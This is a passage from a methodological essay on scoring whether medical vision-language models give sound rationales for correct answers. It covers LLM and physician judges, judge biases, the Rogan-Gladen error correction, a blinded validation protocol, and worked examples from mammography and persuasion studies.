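| Trace score of at least 60% | 90% |

Depending on the rule, the model's CRA ranges from 50% to 90% for the same answers and explanations. The rules also differ in which errors they reject. A 95% cut-off on the trace score and a ban on false statements give similar CRAs (60% and 65%), but they classify 25 of the 100 cases differently. The cut-off accepts the explanation with the imaginary fracture and rejects the one missing a detail about fluid, while the ban does the reverse.

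For most purposes, 75% is the most useful main score. Under its rule, explanations pass despite slips that wouldn't affect a patient's care, but any explanation that names the wrong side fails. Reporting the strict 50% alongside it shows how many of the passing explanations still had a flaw.

An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick almost any CRA in this range, so the threshold should be set before grading starts. If the grading guide proves unworkable once judges begin using it, Jiang and colleagues advise keeping the original ratings, regrading every affected response under the new rules and testing the revised guide on unscored responses.

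## Choosing judges and correcting for their errors

Two judges can apply the same grading guide to the same rationales and arrive at different CRAs. One may miss a misread X-ray, while another may reject a sound explanation because it differs from the reference. An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can partly correct the score.

### Physicians, programs and language models

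| Judge | Cost | Repeatability | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist physician | High for every rationale | Limited, because another physician may grade differently | Misses errors outside her own field |
| Rule-based program | Almost nothing once someone has written it | Perfect | Misreads unexpected wording |
| Language model | Low | Good, but a new prompt or model version can change the grades | Accepts fluent but false claims |

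Physicians' grades are the usual standard, but few studies can afford many of them. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had 600 responses to questions about medical images, with an average of 3.9 reasoning steps each. They considered it too expensive to have a person grade all of the roughly 2,300 steps, so they had 355 graded. Physicians also disagree with each other. In the GPT-4V study, their agreement on image descriptions had a kappa of 0.470.

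A program gives the same explanation the same grade every time. On mammography explanations, the text matcher used by Nam and colleagues also agreed well with a human annotator (kappa 0.78). But a program can reject a correct answer because of its wording. In an example from *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of solutions in mathematics and engineering, a rule-based checker rejected the answer "4pi" because the reference used the Greek letter. A medical program could likewise reject "no vascular markings" if its list contained only "no lung markings".

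Language models handle paraphrase better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but reliability varied considerably with the task, the grading guide and the model. Judging a rationale about an image also requires reading the image, which the judge may do worse than the model it is grading. In the wound study, Busaranuvong and colleagues used four language models as judges. On 56 photographs, half of them of infected wounds, the tested model diagnosed infection with 86.8% accuracy, while the judges scored between 56.4% and 81.8%. The weakest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly classified every infected wound but only 12.9% of the uninfected ones. These figures are a good reason to test a judge's image reading first, but they don't disqualify the judges, because a model that is bad at diagnosing infection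 can still be able to see pus.

One of the four judges, GPT-5.1, had also written the rationales that the tested model was trained on. Language models may rate their own output too highly, which *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) calls self-enhancement bias, and they might also overrate the output of a model that imitates them. A judge from an unrelated model family avoids this risk.

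### Checking claims with code

For some kinds of medical data, a language model can write a program to measure what a rationale describes. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, built such a system for electrocardiograms. Suppose a rationale says that the intervals between heartbeats are irregular, which implies atrial fibrillation. The system checks this in two parts:

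1. For perception, a language model splits the rationale into separate findings and writes code to test each one against the recorded signal. A specialised tool marks where each wave begins and ends, so the code can measure the intervals.
2. For deduction, the system removes the diagnosis from the rationale and searches a database of diagnostic criteria, compiled from four online references, for the closest matches. The rationale does well if those matches belong to the patient's true diagnosis.

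The researchers tested the first part on cardiologists' notes. The code confirmed 83.0% of the individual findings, and every finding in 66.9% of the notes. When the researchers reversed the descriptions, for example changing "ST elevation" to "ST depression", only 12.4% of the altered notes passed. Physicians reviewed a set of rejected original notes and attributed 63% of the rejections to errors by the wave-marking tool. In another 17%, the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong, so even expert text is an imperfect standard.

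The second part can't replace the first, because a rationale can match the right criteria and still misdescribe the patient. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from one ECG but cited deep waves that are typical of a heart attack and weren't in the recording.

Code suits ECGs because many findings are intervals and heights that a program can measure. Xu and colleagues suggest that vision models could do the same for radiology by locating abnormal masses. The judge would then inherit the vision model's errors, and a finding such as "hazy opacity" is harder to measure than the width of a wave.

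### What the judge should see

A judge needs the image to check claims about it, but having the image doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, tested this with PET/CT scans, which show both anatomy and where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. They paired each scan with a true or false statement about an organ, a lesion, a measurement or a disease, and asked VLMs whether the statement fitted the scan. In some runs they attached a plausible but incorrect rationale. Recall in this table is the share of false statements that a model caught:

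| Model | Recall, no rationale | Recall, machine-written rationale | Recall, clinician's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 30% of the false statements when a clinician's rationale was attached, up from 12% without one. Machine-written rationales made both Gemini models miss fewer false statements, but left Med-Flamingo almost unable to do the task. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' prose is more persuasive because it resembles the medical text in the models' training data. This explanation is plausible but untested.

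The models were poor judges even without a rationale. Only half of the statements that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged were false. If half of all the statements were false, as in two of the benchmark's four stages, the model must have flagged 88% of both the true and the false statements, which is no better than chance. With the clinician's rationale, it would have flagged 70% of the false statements and about 76% of the true ones. The rationale evidently made the model accept more statements of both kinds, but it could not have done much damage to the model's ability to tell them apart, which was already poor. The higher acceptance rate matters for CRA because a judge that accepts more explanations, whether right or wrong, produces a higher score.

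One remedy is to check a rationale's claims separately from its prose. Busaranuvong and colleagues had each judge list which of nine wound signs a rationale asserted or denied, then compare each entry with the photograph. An evaluator could run these steps as separate calls and give the second call only the image and the list, so that a fluent argument can't influence the check.

Reference explanations help judges but can also bias them. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on general tasks such as mathematics and creative writing. Seeing a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 69.2% to 74.0%. But when the researchers rewrote the worse responses to exploit the reference, for instance by copying its style, the reference lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Judges also favoured responses that followed the reference's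 method, even when that method was unsuitable. A medical judge with this bias could reject a rationale that cites a valid sign of pneumothorax missing from the reference.

Li and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which judges scoring several criteria tended to give similar scores on all of them. If a judge grades the image findings, medical knowledge and inference in one call, a strong inference may therefore raise the score for a misread image. Grading each part in a separate call should reduce this effect.

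### Whether knowing the answer makes a judge lenient

CRA covers only correct answers, so a judge who receives only the rationales that count towards it can infer that every answer is right, even without the answer key. The judge may then read a vague sentence charitably or fail to check a step that seems to lead to the right answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes flawed reasoning behind a correct answer as the most critical case for judges, and adds that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer.

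The existing evidence is indirect. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often language models marked a response "correct" when they weren't applying the criteria properly. The rate was 99% for Llama2-70B, 87% for Mistral-7B and 19% for JudgeLM-7B. These models are old, and the study measured a general tendency to approve, which a judge could show whether or not it has the right answer.

Some grading guides are explicitly lenient. Jung and colleagues pass a reasoning step if it agrees with the reference reasoning or if it contributes to the correct answer, and a step can contribute simply by naming that answer. "The missing lung markings on the left indicate a pneumothorax" could pass this way even if the pneumothorax is on the right. The second criterion is sensibly meant to credit valid reasoning that the reference omits, but it is too lenient for CRA.

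No published experiment appears to isolate this kind of leniency with medical images. Researchers could easily run one by planting known errors in a set of rationales, then telling one group of judges that the answers are correct, telling another that they are wrong, and telling a third nothing. If the first group accepted more of the planted errors than the group told nothing, the difference would measure the leniency.

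Until someone does this, withholding the answer is safer than asking judges to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues told their language-model judges not to assess whether the answer was medically correct, but such instructions may not work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see earlier scores and found that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of those scores in the case tested. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, by contrast, the radiologist who graded 20 cases saw the model's diagnosis but did not know the true pathology.

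Some cases are too hard to grade when the answer is hidden. Physicians in the GPT-4V study missed more than a fifth of the quiz questions when they worked from memory. A practical compromise is to grade twice, first without the answer and the reference explanation and then with them.

### How well judges agree with people

The study by Jung and colleagues provides unusually direct evidence on a language-model judge of medical reasoning. GPT-5-mini and one medical student independently graded the same responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

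| What they graded | Items | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 600 answers | 86.4% | 0.713 |
| Whether a step agrees with the reference | 355 steps | 85.2% | 0.714 |
| Whether a step contributes to the answer | 355 steps | 82.9% | 0.668 |
| Whether a step passes on either criterion | 355 steps | 84.8% | 0.709 |

The judge agreed with the student about as well on reasoning steps as on answers. But computing CRA requires a verdict on the whole rationale, and each additional step is another chance to disagree. The 355 steps came from 100 responses, or about 3.6 steps each. If disagreements were independent, the judge and the student would agree on every step in about 56% of responses. They would agree more often on whether the whole rationale passes, since a disagreement about one step doesn't matter if both judge another step to be wrong.

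The comparison also used only one human grader, a student who was not a specialist, so we can't tell whether the judge or the student was right when they disagreed. And the sample included incorrect answers, while CRA needs the judge's error rates on rationales for correct answers only. Those rates may well differ if judges are lenient towards correct answers.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues used three judges that agreed closely on 1,000 outputs (0.874 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters), but models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

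Judges can agree closely while applying a flawed guide. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined criteria that physicians and other experts had written for three text-only medical benchmarks. Five language models agreed well when they applied one benchmark's criteria to responses (kappa 0.74–0.88), but barely agreed when they looked for flaws in the criteria themselves (0.08–0.30). GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria for bundling several requirements into one item, but at least three of the five models agreed on that flaw in only 11.3%.

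To see whether bundling affects scores, Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria into separate items and regraded the same responses. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points, since a response that met one requirement no longer earned full marks. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised them by 18.9 points in one test, since meeting some of the requirements now earned partial credit. The effects reversed for criteria that deduct points. Across whole benchmarks, the changes were much smaller and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

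Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled criteria but acknowledge that a bundle may be intentional. Criteria for rationales are often bundled intentionally. If either of two signs is enough to establish a pneumothorax, "cites at least one of these signs" is the right criterion, and splitting it would penalise a sound explanation for citing only one.

### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate what CRA would have been without the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of sound rationales that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsound rationales that it rejects.

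The judge's accepted rationales are a mixture of sound ones and unsound ones that slipped through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

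Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound rationales, rejects 70% of unsound ones and accepts 80% overall. The corrected CRA is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%. Out of 1,000 rationales, about 769 are sound, and the judge accepts about 731 of those and 69 of the 231 unsound ones, for a total of 800.

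The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With the same judge, a true CRA of 50% would appear as 62.5%, and one of 95% as about 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low scores and understates high ones. For this judge, the change from overstating to understating occurs at 85.7%. Raw scores therefore understate the difference between good and bad models.

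Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires human grades, which raises the question of whether to use the judge at all. Suppose physicians grade 200 rationales and the true CRA is 77%. The margins below assume that the judge from the example can grade an unlimited number of further rationales:

| How the evaluator estimates CRA | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Physicians' 200 grades alone | ±5.8 points |
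| Judge's rate, corrected with the formula | ±6.2 points |
| Physicians' and judge's grades combined | ±4.3 points |

The corrected score is less precise than the physicians' grades alone, even with unlimited grading by the judge, because uncertainty about the judge's error rates carries over into the result. For the corrected score to be more precise at this CRA, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 88% on both. When Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on people's preferences between chatbot responses, none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

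The third row uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the physicians' grades and uses the judge only to adjust for chance differences between the graded sample and the full set. Suppose physicians accept 75% of their 200 rationales, while the judge accepts 78% of those 200 and 80% of the full set. The judge's figures suggest that the sample was slightly worse than average, so the method adds a fraction of the 2-point difference to the physicians' figure. If the fraction is 0.7, the estimate is 76.4%. The fraction is smaller when the judge is less accurate, so a bad judge does little harm. Apart from chance differences, the method requires the graded sample to represent the full set, whereas the formula can tolerate a sample with a different share of sound rationales.

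### When the correction fails

The formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. When J is close to zero, the judge accepts sound and unsound rationales at nearly the same rate, and small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the corrected score.

The error rates must also be measured on the kind of rationale that the evaluator is grading. The ECG system accepted 66.9% of genuine cardiologists' notes and rejected 87.6% of reversed ones. For most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of rationales passed in full. Entering 10% into the formula gives an impossible true rate of −4%. Models' rationales evidently differ from cardiologists' notes in ways that affect the system's error rates, perhaps because the models' rationales contain more findings and so have more chances to fail.

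The most serious failure occurs when the judge's errors differ between models. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the rationales from each of two models. Its sensitivity is 95% for both, but its specificity is 70% for the first and 50% for the second, which writes more persuasively. The corrected CRAs are 77% and 67%. An evaluator who measured the judge's errors only on the first model would report 77% for both.

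*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's responses (J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
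| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion more extreme. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method identified the better model, and it still overestimated that model's lead.

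Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear sign that a shared correction may mislead, but a shared correction can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

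Such differences are especially likely when a model has been trained against the judge. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5-mini both to reward valid reasoning steps during training and to evaluate the result. By GPT-5-mini's grades, training reduced the share of first errors that came early in the reasoning by 45 points, from 58.6% to 13.4%. The share also fell when judges not used in training graded the reasoning, but by less, 38 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33 points with GPT-5.4.

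### A blinded validation sample

The following protocol would provide the error rates that the correction needs:

1. For each model, draw a random sample of rationales from its correct answers, or use all of them if there are fewer than about 200. Don't select them by the judge's verdict, which would distort the error rates.
2. Mix in some rationales for incorrect answers, so that graders can't assume the answer is right. Leave these out of the calculation.
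3. Remove model names, final answers and sentences that merely restate the answer. Shuffle the models together.
4. Have two specialists grade every rationale independently, using the image, the case history and the grading guide. Include a "can't tell" option. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which checked its judge against two reviewers on 380 samples, also let reviewers mark a response as more precise than the reference.
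5. Show the specialists the correct answer and the reference explanation, and have them grade again without erasing the first marks. A rise in the pass rate may indicate leniency, although the reference may also have taught them something.
6. Calculate kappa between the specialists before they discuss any cases. A third specialist then settles the disagreements in the second set of grades, which become the standard.
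7. Run the judge on the same rationales, with its prompt fixed in advance and no access to the human grades. Calculate its sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with confidence intervals.
8. Plant errors in some of the sound rationales, such as a switched side or an invented finding, and record how many the judge catches. Keep these results separate, since planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

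If J is low for any model, or clearly differs between models, the evaluator should base the comparison on the specialists' grades and use the judge only to find cases worth a closer look.

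## Scores that separate the rationale from the answer

If an evaluator publishes only the share of correct answers and the share of correct rationales, readers can't calculate CRA, because those numbers don't show how many of the correct rationales came with correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and writes 70 correct rationales. At best, all 70 accompany correct answers, and CRA is 70/80, or 87.5%. At worst, 20 of them accompany the 20 wrong answers, which leaves 50 with correct answers, and CRA is 50/80, or 62.5%. If the same proportion of rationales is correct for right and wrong answers, CRA is 70%.

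For answer accuracy a and rationale accuracy r, CRA lies between (a + r − 1) / a and r / a, and never below 0 or above 1. The range is narrow when nearly all answers are correct. If a is 95% and r is 70%, CRA is between 68.4% and 73.7%. If both are 40%, which is about where some medical VLMs score, CRA can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

We can calculate CRA from these totals if we also know how often the answer and the rationale are both wrong. If that happens in 10 of the 100 cases, at least one is correct in the other 90. With 80 correct answers and 70 correct rationales, both are correct in 80 + 70 − 90 = 60 cases, so CRA is 60/80, or 75%.

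### What each score rewards

Using the cells defined earlier (A for both correct, B for only the answer correct, C for only the rationale correct and D for neither), the main options are:

| Score | Formula | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | A / (A + B) | Sound rationales for correct answers | A model that is rarely right can score 100% |
| Joint accuracy | A / N | Getting both right | Hides whether the answers or the rationales improved |
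| Rationale accuracy over all cases | (A + C) / N | Sound rationales for any answer | Depends on what counts as a correct rationale for a wrong answer |
| Validity difference | A / (A + B) − C / (C + D) | Rationales that get worse when the answer is wrong | Can be large when most rationales are bad |
| Four cells | A, B, C and D, each divided by N | Nothing by itself, but it yields all the scores above | Doesn't rank models, and rounding can blur small cells |
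| One score per part | For example, correct findings / correct answers | Strength in that part | Doesn't show how often all parts are correct together |

The validity difference is useful to a clinician who hopes to spot wrong answers by their bad rationales. But suppose one model's rationales are sound for 90% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones, while another's are sound for 50% and 10%. The second model has the larger difference (40 points versus 5), although half of its correct answers come with bad explanations.

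Like the pair of overall rates, scores for separate parts don't show how often both parts are correct together. If the findings are correct in 80% of rationales and the inference in 70%, both could be correct in anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### How the scores developed

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues scored answers and rationales separately in a test of image understanding in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). Their dataset, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), has 290,000 multiple-choice questions about film scenes. A model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales, and the main score counts only the cases where both picks are right. Their own model scored 65.1% on answers, 67.3% on rationales and 44.0% on both. People scored 91%, 93% and 85%.

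Dividing the joint score by the answer score gives the model a CRA of 67.6%, almost the same as its rationale accuracy of 67.3% over all questions. Answering correctly evidently made it no more likely to pick the right rationale. The model receives the correct answer before it picks a rationale, even if it chose a different answer, which helps explain this result. *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) objects that this setup assumes a perfect answering model and can't capture causal reasoning, and supplies the model's own answer instead. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) reports that supplying the correct answer was still the default.

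When rationales are ready-made, a model can often pick the right one without the image. BERT, a language model given no images, chose the right VCR rationale 64.5% of the time, less than 3 points behind the model that was given them. This weakens the case for ready-made rationales, which might appeal to medical evaluators because they remove the need for a judge.

In *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering*, Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues (2020) had a model write rationales for VCR questions. Training it on answers and rationales together raised its answer accuracy from 69.6% to 70.5% and the average similarity of its rationales to the reference rationales from 0.57 to 0.60. These figures don't show whether the better rationales went with the correct answers. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred the trained model's rationales in 80 of 100 cases. However, the judges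 saw the correct answer next to each rationale, and at 70.5% accuracy the model would have chosen a wrong answer in about 30 of those cases.

Kayser and colleagues came much closer to CRA with the benchmark *e-ViL* (2021). Its explanation score, S_E, is the average grade of the explanations that accompany correct answers. Its overall score is S_O = S_T × S_E, where S_T is the task score, usually accuracy, so S_O is a version of joint accuracy with partial credit. The researchers multiplied the two scores so that a model that did poorly on the task couldn't get a high overall score from a few good explanations.

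The grading procedure in *e-ViL* has two features that medical studies could copy. Annotators first answered each question themselves, and the researchers discarded the grades of anyone who got it wrong. Annotators also graded explanations written by people, which provided a human baseline that the GPT-4V study lacked. They rated whether each explanation justified the answer by choosing "yes" (1 point), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). The human explanations averaged between 76% and 85% on the three datasets, so a model with an S_E of 75% would be close to the human level on two of them.

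In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning contained errors when its final answer was correct. CRA is 100% minus this "trace error". They found that feedback on final answers alone produced correct answers efficiently, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it. They consider the final answer a fairly complete measure of performance when users can check it quickly. A diagnosis from a scan is rarely that easy to check, which is a good argument for measuring CRA in medicine.

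In 2024, Li, Ma and Peng also required the rationale in a "double-correct prediction" to rest on valid visual evidence. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly reports a red traffic light in a photograph but bases its answer on red balloons. They scored predictions and rationales separately and reported gains of up to 10.1% in prediction accuracy and 7.5% in locating the evidence. Neither gain measures how much more often the model got both right in the same case.

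*Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk, 2025) gives a version of the four cells for images with several valid rationales. Suppose a photograph of a cat has three reference rationales: round eyes, a furry body and a triangular face. A model that answers "cat" and names two of them adds 2/3 of a case to cell A and 1/3 to cell B. This suits diagnoses with several signs, but the formula counts only the reference rationales the model found, so it doesn't penalize a model for adding a sign that isn't there.

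### The visual persuasion study

Lee and colleagues' non-medical study of persuasive images reports all four cells and the share of valid rationales for correct and incorrect answers. A model sees an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and decides whether the image conveys the message persuasively. The reference label comes from human ratings, and the researchers kept only images on which at least 75% of the votes agreed.

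A rationale is valid if it passes two checks. GPT-6 Astra judges whether its claims are grounded in the image, and GPT-5 judges whether it supports the model's own answer. Neither check depends on whether that answer is correct. The researchers tested four small open models before and after training on rationales written by larger models, using about 206 test cases in each of five runs:

| Model | A | B | C | D | CRA | Valid rationales among wrong answers |
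|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 40.3% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 13.8% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 61.5% | 13.3% | 20.3% | 4.9% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, untrained | 39.7% | 16.3% | 25.4% | 18.5% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, trained | 51.9% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 7.1% | 71.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 25.0% | 30.7% | 17.7% | 26.7% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
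| Gemma-3-4B, trained | 61.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, untrained | 26.4% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 28.3% | 50.7% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, trained | 60.9% | 12.4% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 83.1% | 74.7% |

Joint accuracy (cell A) rose for every model, from 32.9% to 58.9% on average, but for different reasons. Phi's rose by 12 points, almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly, since its CRA hardly changed. Gemma's rose by 36 points, mostly because its rationales improved. If its CRA had stayed at 44.8%, more correct answers alone would have raised its joint accuracy by only about 9 points.

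Training also made the rationales less useful for spotting wrong answers. Before training, 56.0% of Phi's answers were correct overall, compared with 61.0% of those with valid rationales. After training, the figures were 72.7% and 71.9%. For all four trained models, the accuracy of answers with valid rationales was within 2 percentage points of overall accuracy, so a reader who checked the rationales against the images would learn almost nothing about whether to accept the answers.

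I would not expect the same result in medicine, where a wrong answer more often comes with a false statement.

People can reasonably disagree about the same advertisement, so a model can defend the minority view without misdescribing anything. In the GPT-4V study, by contrast, flawed medical knowledge was about three times as common with wrong answers as with correct ones.

The study also shows why validity needs two checks, one for whether the rationale matches the image and one for whether it supports the answer. One model, trained with a reward only for correct answers, called a first-aid kit a "gift box" but still correctly judged the image unpersuasive. In that setting, 27 of its 31 ungrounded rationales came with correct answers. The same kind of model also argued that an image of a hazard near a gas stove was persuasive, then correctly answered "No". Of 21 such contradictory responses,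 17 had the correct answer.

Overall validity can't be calculated from the separate rates for the two checks. For the untrained Gemma, 52.4% of rationales were grounded and 83.7% supported the answer, so anywhere from 36.1% to 52.4% could have passed both checks. The four cells show that 42.7% passed both.

The validity rates may be somewhat too low. On 300 rationales that people also graded, the judge, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 247 as grounded, while the human majority accepted 271. The judge rejected 33 that the majority accepted and accepted 9 that the majority rejected.

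### The mammography study

Nam and colleagues use the same four cells, but they count reasoning as correct if the explanation names or implies the reference category, whether or not it supports the model's answer. In *e-ViL*, an explanation for a wrong answer always counts as false, so cell C is empty. In the persuasion study, cell C holds 18–25% of cases because a rationale can be valid while supporting a wrong answer. Rationale accuracy over all cases and the validity difference depend on this definition, so they aren't comparable between the three studies. CRA avoids this problem because it leaves out wrong answers.

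The mammography study tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on RSNA, a dataset of single images, and EMBED, a dataset of whole exams with up to 15 views. On RSNA's BI-RADS task, MedGemma-4B got both the answer and the reasoning wrong in 56% of cases, Lingshu-7B in 83%, InternVL3-8B in 89% and Qwen2-VL-7B in 92%.

Nam and colleagues don't report CRA, but their other figures are enough to estimate it. Cell A equals answer accuracy plus reasoning accuracy plus cell D, minus 100%. For MedGemma on RSNA, that is 42.4 + 35.8 + 56 − 100, or 34.2%, and dividing by the answer accuracy of 42.4% gives a CRA of about 81%. The ranges below allow for rounding in the published figures, and all rates cover only cases with a readable explanation:

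| Model | RSNA answers | RSNA reasoning | RSNA CRA | EMBED answers | EMBED reasoning | EMBED CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 35.8% | 79–82% | 36.8% | 20.9% | 42–44% |
| Lingshu-7B | 12.3% | 16.6% | 94–100% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 28–30% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.7% | 7.1% | 67–91% | 15.4% | 2.3% | At most 15% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.9% | 11.4% | 98–100% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 19–43% |

MedGemma's answer accuracy was only about 6 points lower on EMBED than on RSNA, but its CRA was roughly half as high. Lingshu's CRA fell from nearly 100% on RSNA to about 29% on EMBED. A model's CRA on one mammography dataset is evidently a poor predictor of its CRA on another, even when the question and answer categories are the same.

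The wide range for Qwen on RSNA comes from rounding. Its correct answers make up only 3.7% of the readable cases, so a rounding error of half a point in cell D moves CRA by more than 10 points. Publishing the number of cases in each cell would remove this uncertainty. On EMBED, the two overall rates are enough to show that Qwen's CRA is at most 15%. Only 2.3% of its explanations were correct, and CRA would reach 15% only if all of them accompanied correct answers.

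Nam and colleagues also report reasoning accuracy minus answer accuracy, which is a poor substitute for the four cells. For InternVL on EMBED, around 3% of cases had only a correct answer and around 3% had only a correct explanation. These cancelled out, leaving a difference of −0.1 points, even though most of the model's correct answers had incorrect explanations.

Lingshu's results on EMBED look like the opposite problem. In 54.6% of cases, its explanation pointed to the right category but its answer was wrong. Nam and colleagues describe this as a collapse in which the model gives a fixed wrong category even when its rationale is correct. The rationales may also deserve little credit, because 62.1% of EMBED exams belong to category 1 (negative). A model that described nearly every breast as normal would have "correct" reasoning about 62% of the time, close to Lingshu's 57.6%. The published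 figures don't show whether Lingshu did this.

The same doubt applies to the study's "recoverable rate", the share of a model's confident errors whose explanation contains the right answer. If a model's explanations always described the most common category, many of its errors would count as recoverable even if it never used the image.

### Whether a matcher would catch the "normal" explanation

In the earlier example, InternVL correctly answered 0 but described a normal breast, which fits category 1. A program that extracts only a named category can't put this case in cell B. If the explanation mentions "BI-RADS 0" while describing a normal breast, the program extracts 0 and puts the case in cell A. If the explanation names no category, the program has nothing to extract and the case is left out of the score.

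The program used by Nam and colleagues looks for a named category and also translates descriptions into categories, so that "no abnormality" becomes 1. This translation should have exposed the contradiction, but the program still counted the explanation as agreeing with the answer. Presumably the explanation also named category 0, and the program gave the name priority over the description.

A better program would record the two readings separately. Here the answer and the named category are both 0 but the described category is 1, so the program would refer the case to a radiologist. This would catch contradictions within the text, but not a consistent description of something that isn't in the image. A model that answers 4 (suspicious) and invents a suspicious mass would still pass if the reference category is also 4.

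The program's kappa of 0.78 is little reassurance on this point. A human annotator read 120 explanations, 15 for each model and task, and noted which category each one supported. Given the models' accuracies, only about 10 of the 60 BI-RADS explanations would have accompanied correct answers, about one of them from InternVL. So the check covered few cases that count towards CRA. It also measured only whether the program and the annotator extracted the same category, not whether the description was true of the mammogram.

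A larger comparison gives more reason for caution. The researchers used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to extract categories from about 8,000 explanations. Its categories matched the program's for 93.5% of MedGemma's BI-RADS explanations, but only 60.9% of InternVL's and 58.0% of Lingshu's, the two models with near-perfect CRAs on RSNA. Nam and colleagues call the program's rates a conservative lower bound because most disagreements involve explanations that describe a finding without naming a category. That description seems too generous for CRA, since the disagreements went in both directions and the program wrongly passed the "normal" explanation.

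Matching categories is even easier for breast density, the study's other task. The density categories are themselves short descriptions, such as "scattered fibroglandular", so an explanation can pass by repeating the definition of the chosen answer. Lingshu had a CRA of at least 98% on this task, although it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring unreadable explanations. The program could read only 66.3% of Qwen's BI-RADS explanations on RSNA, so the score left out roughly 15% of Qwen's correct answers. Counting those as incorrect rationales would lower its CRA from 67–91% to about 57–77%. Evaluators can show the effect of this choice by reporting the number of unreadable explanations separately for correct and incorrect answers.

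## Comparing models and reporting uncertainty

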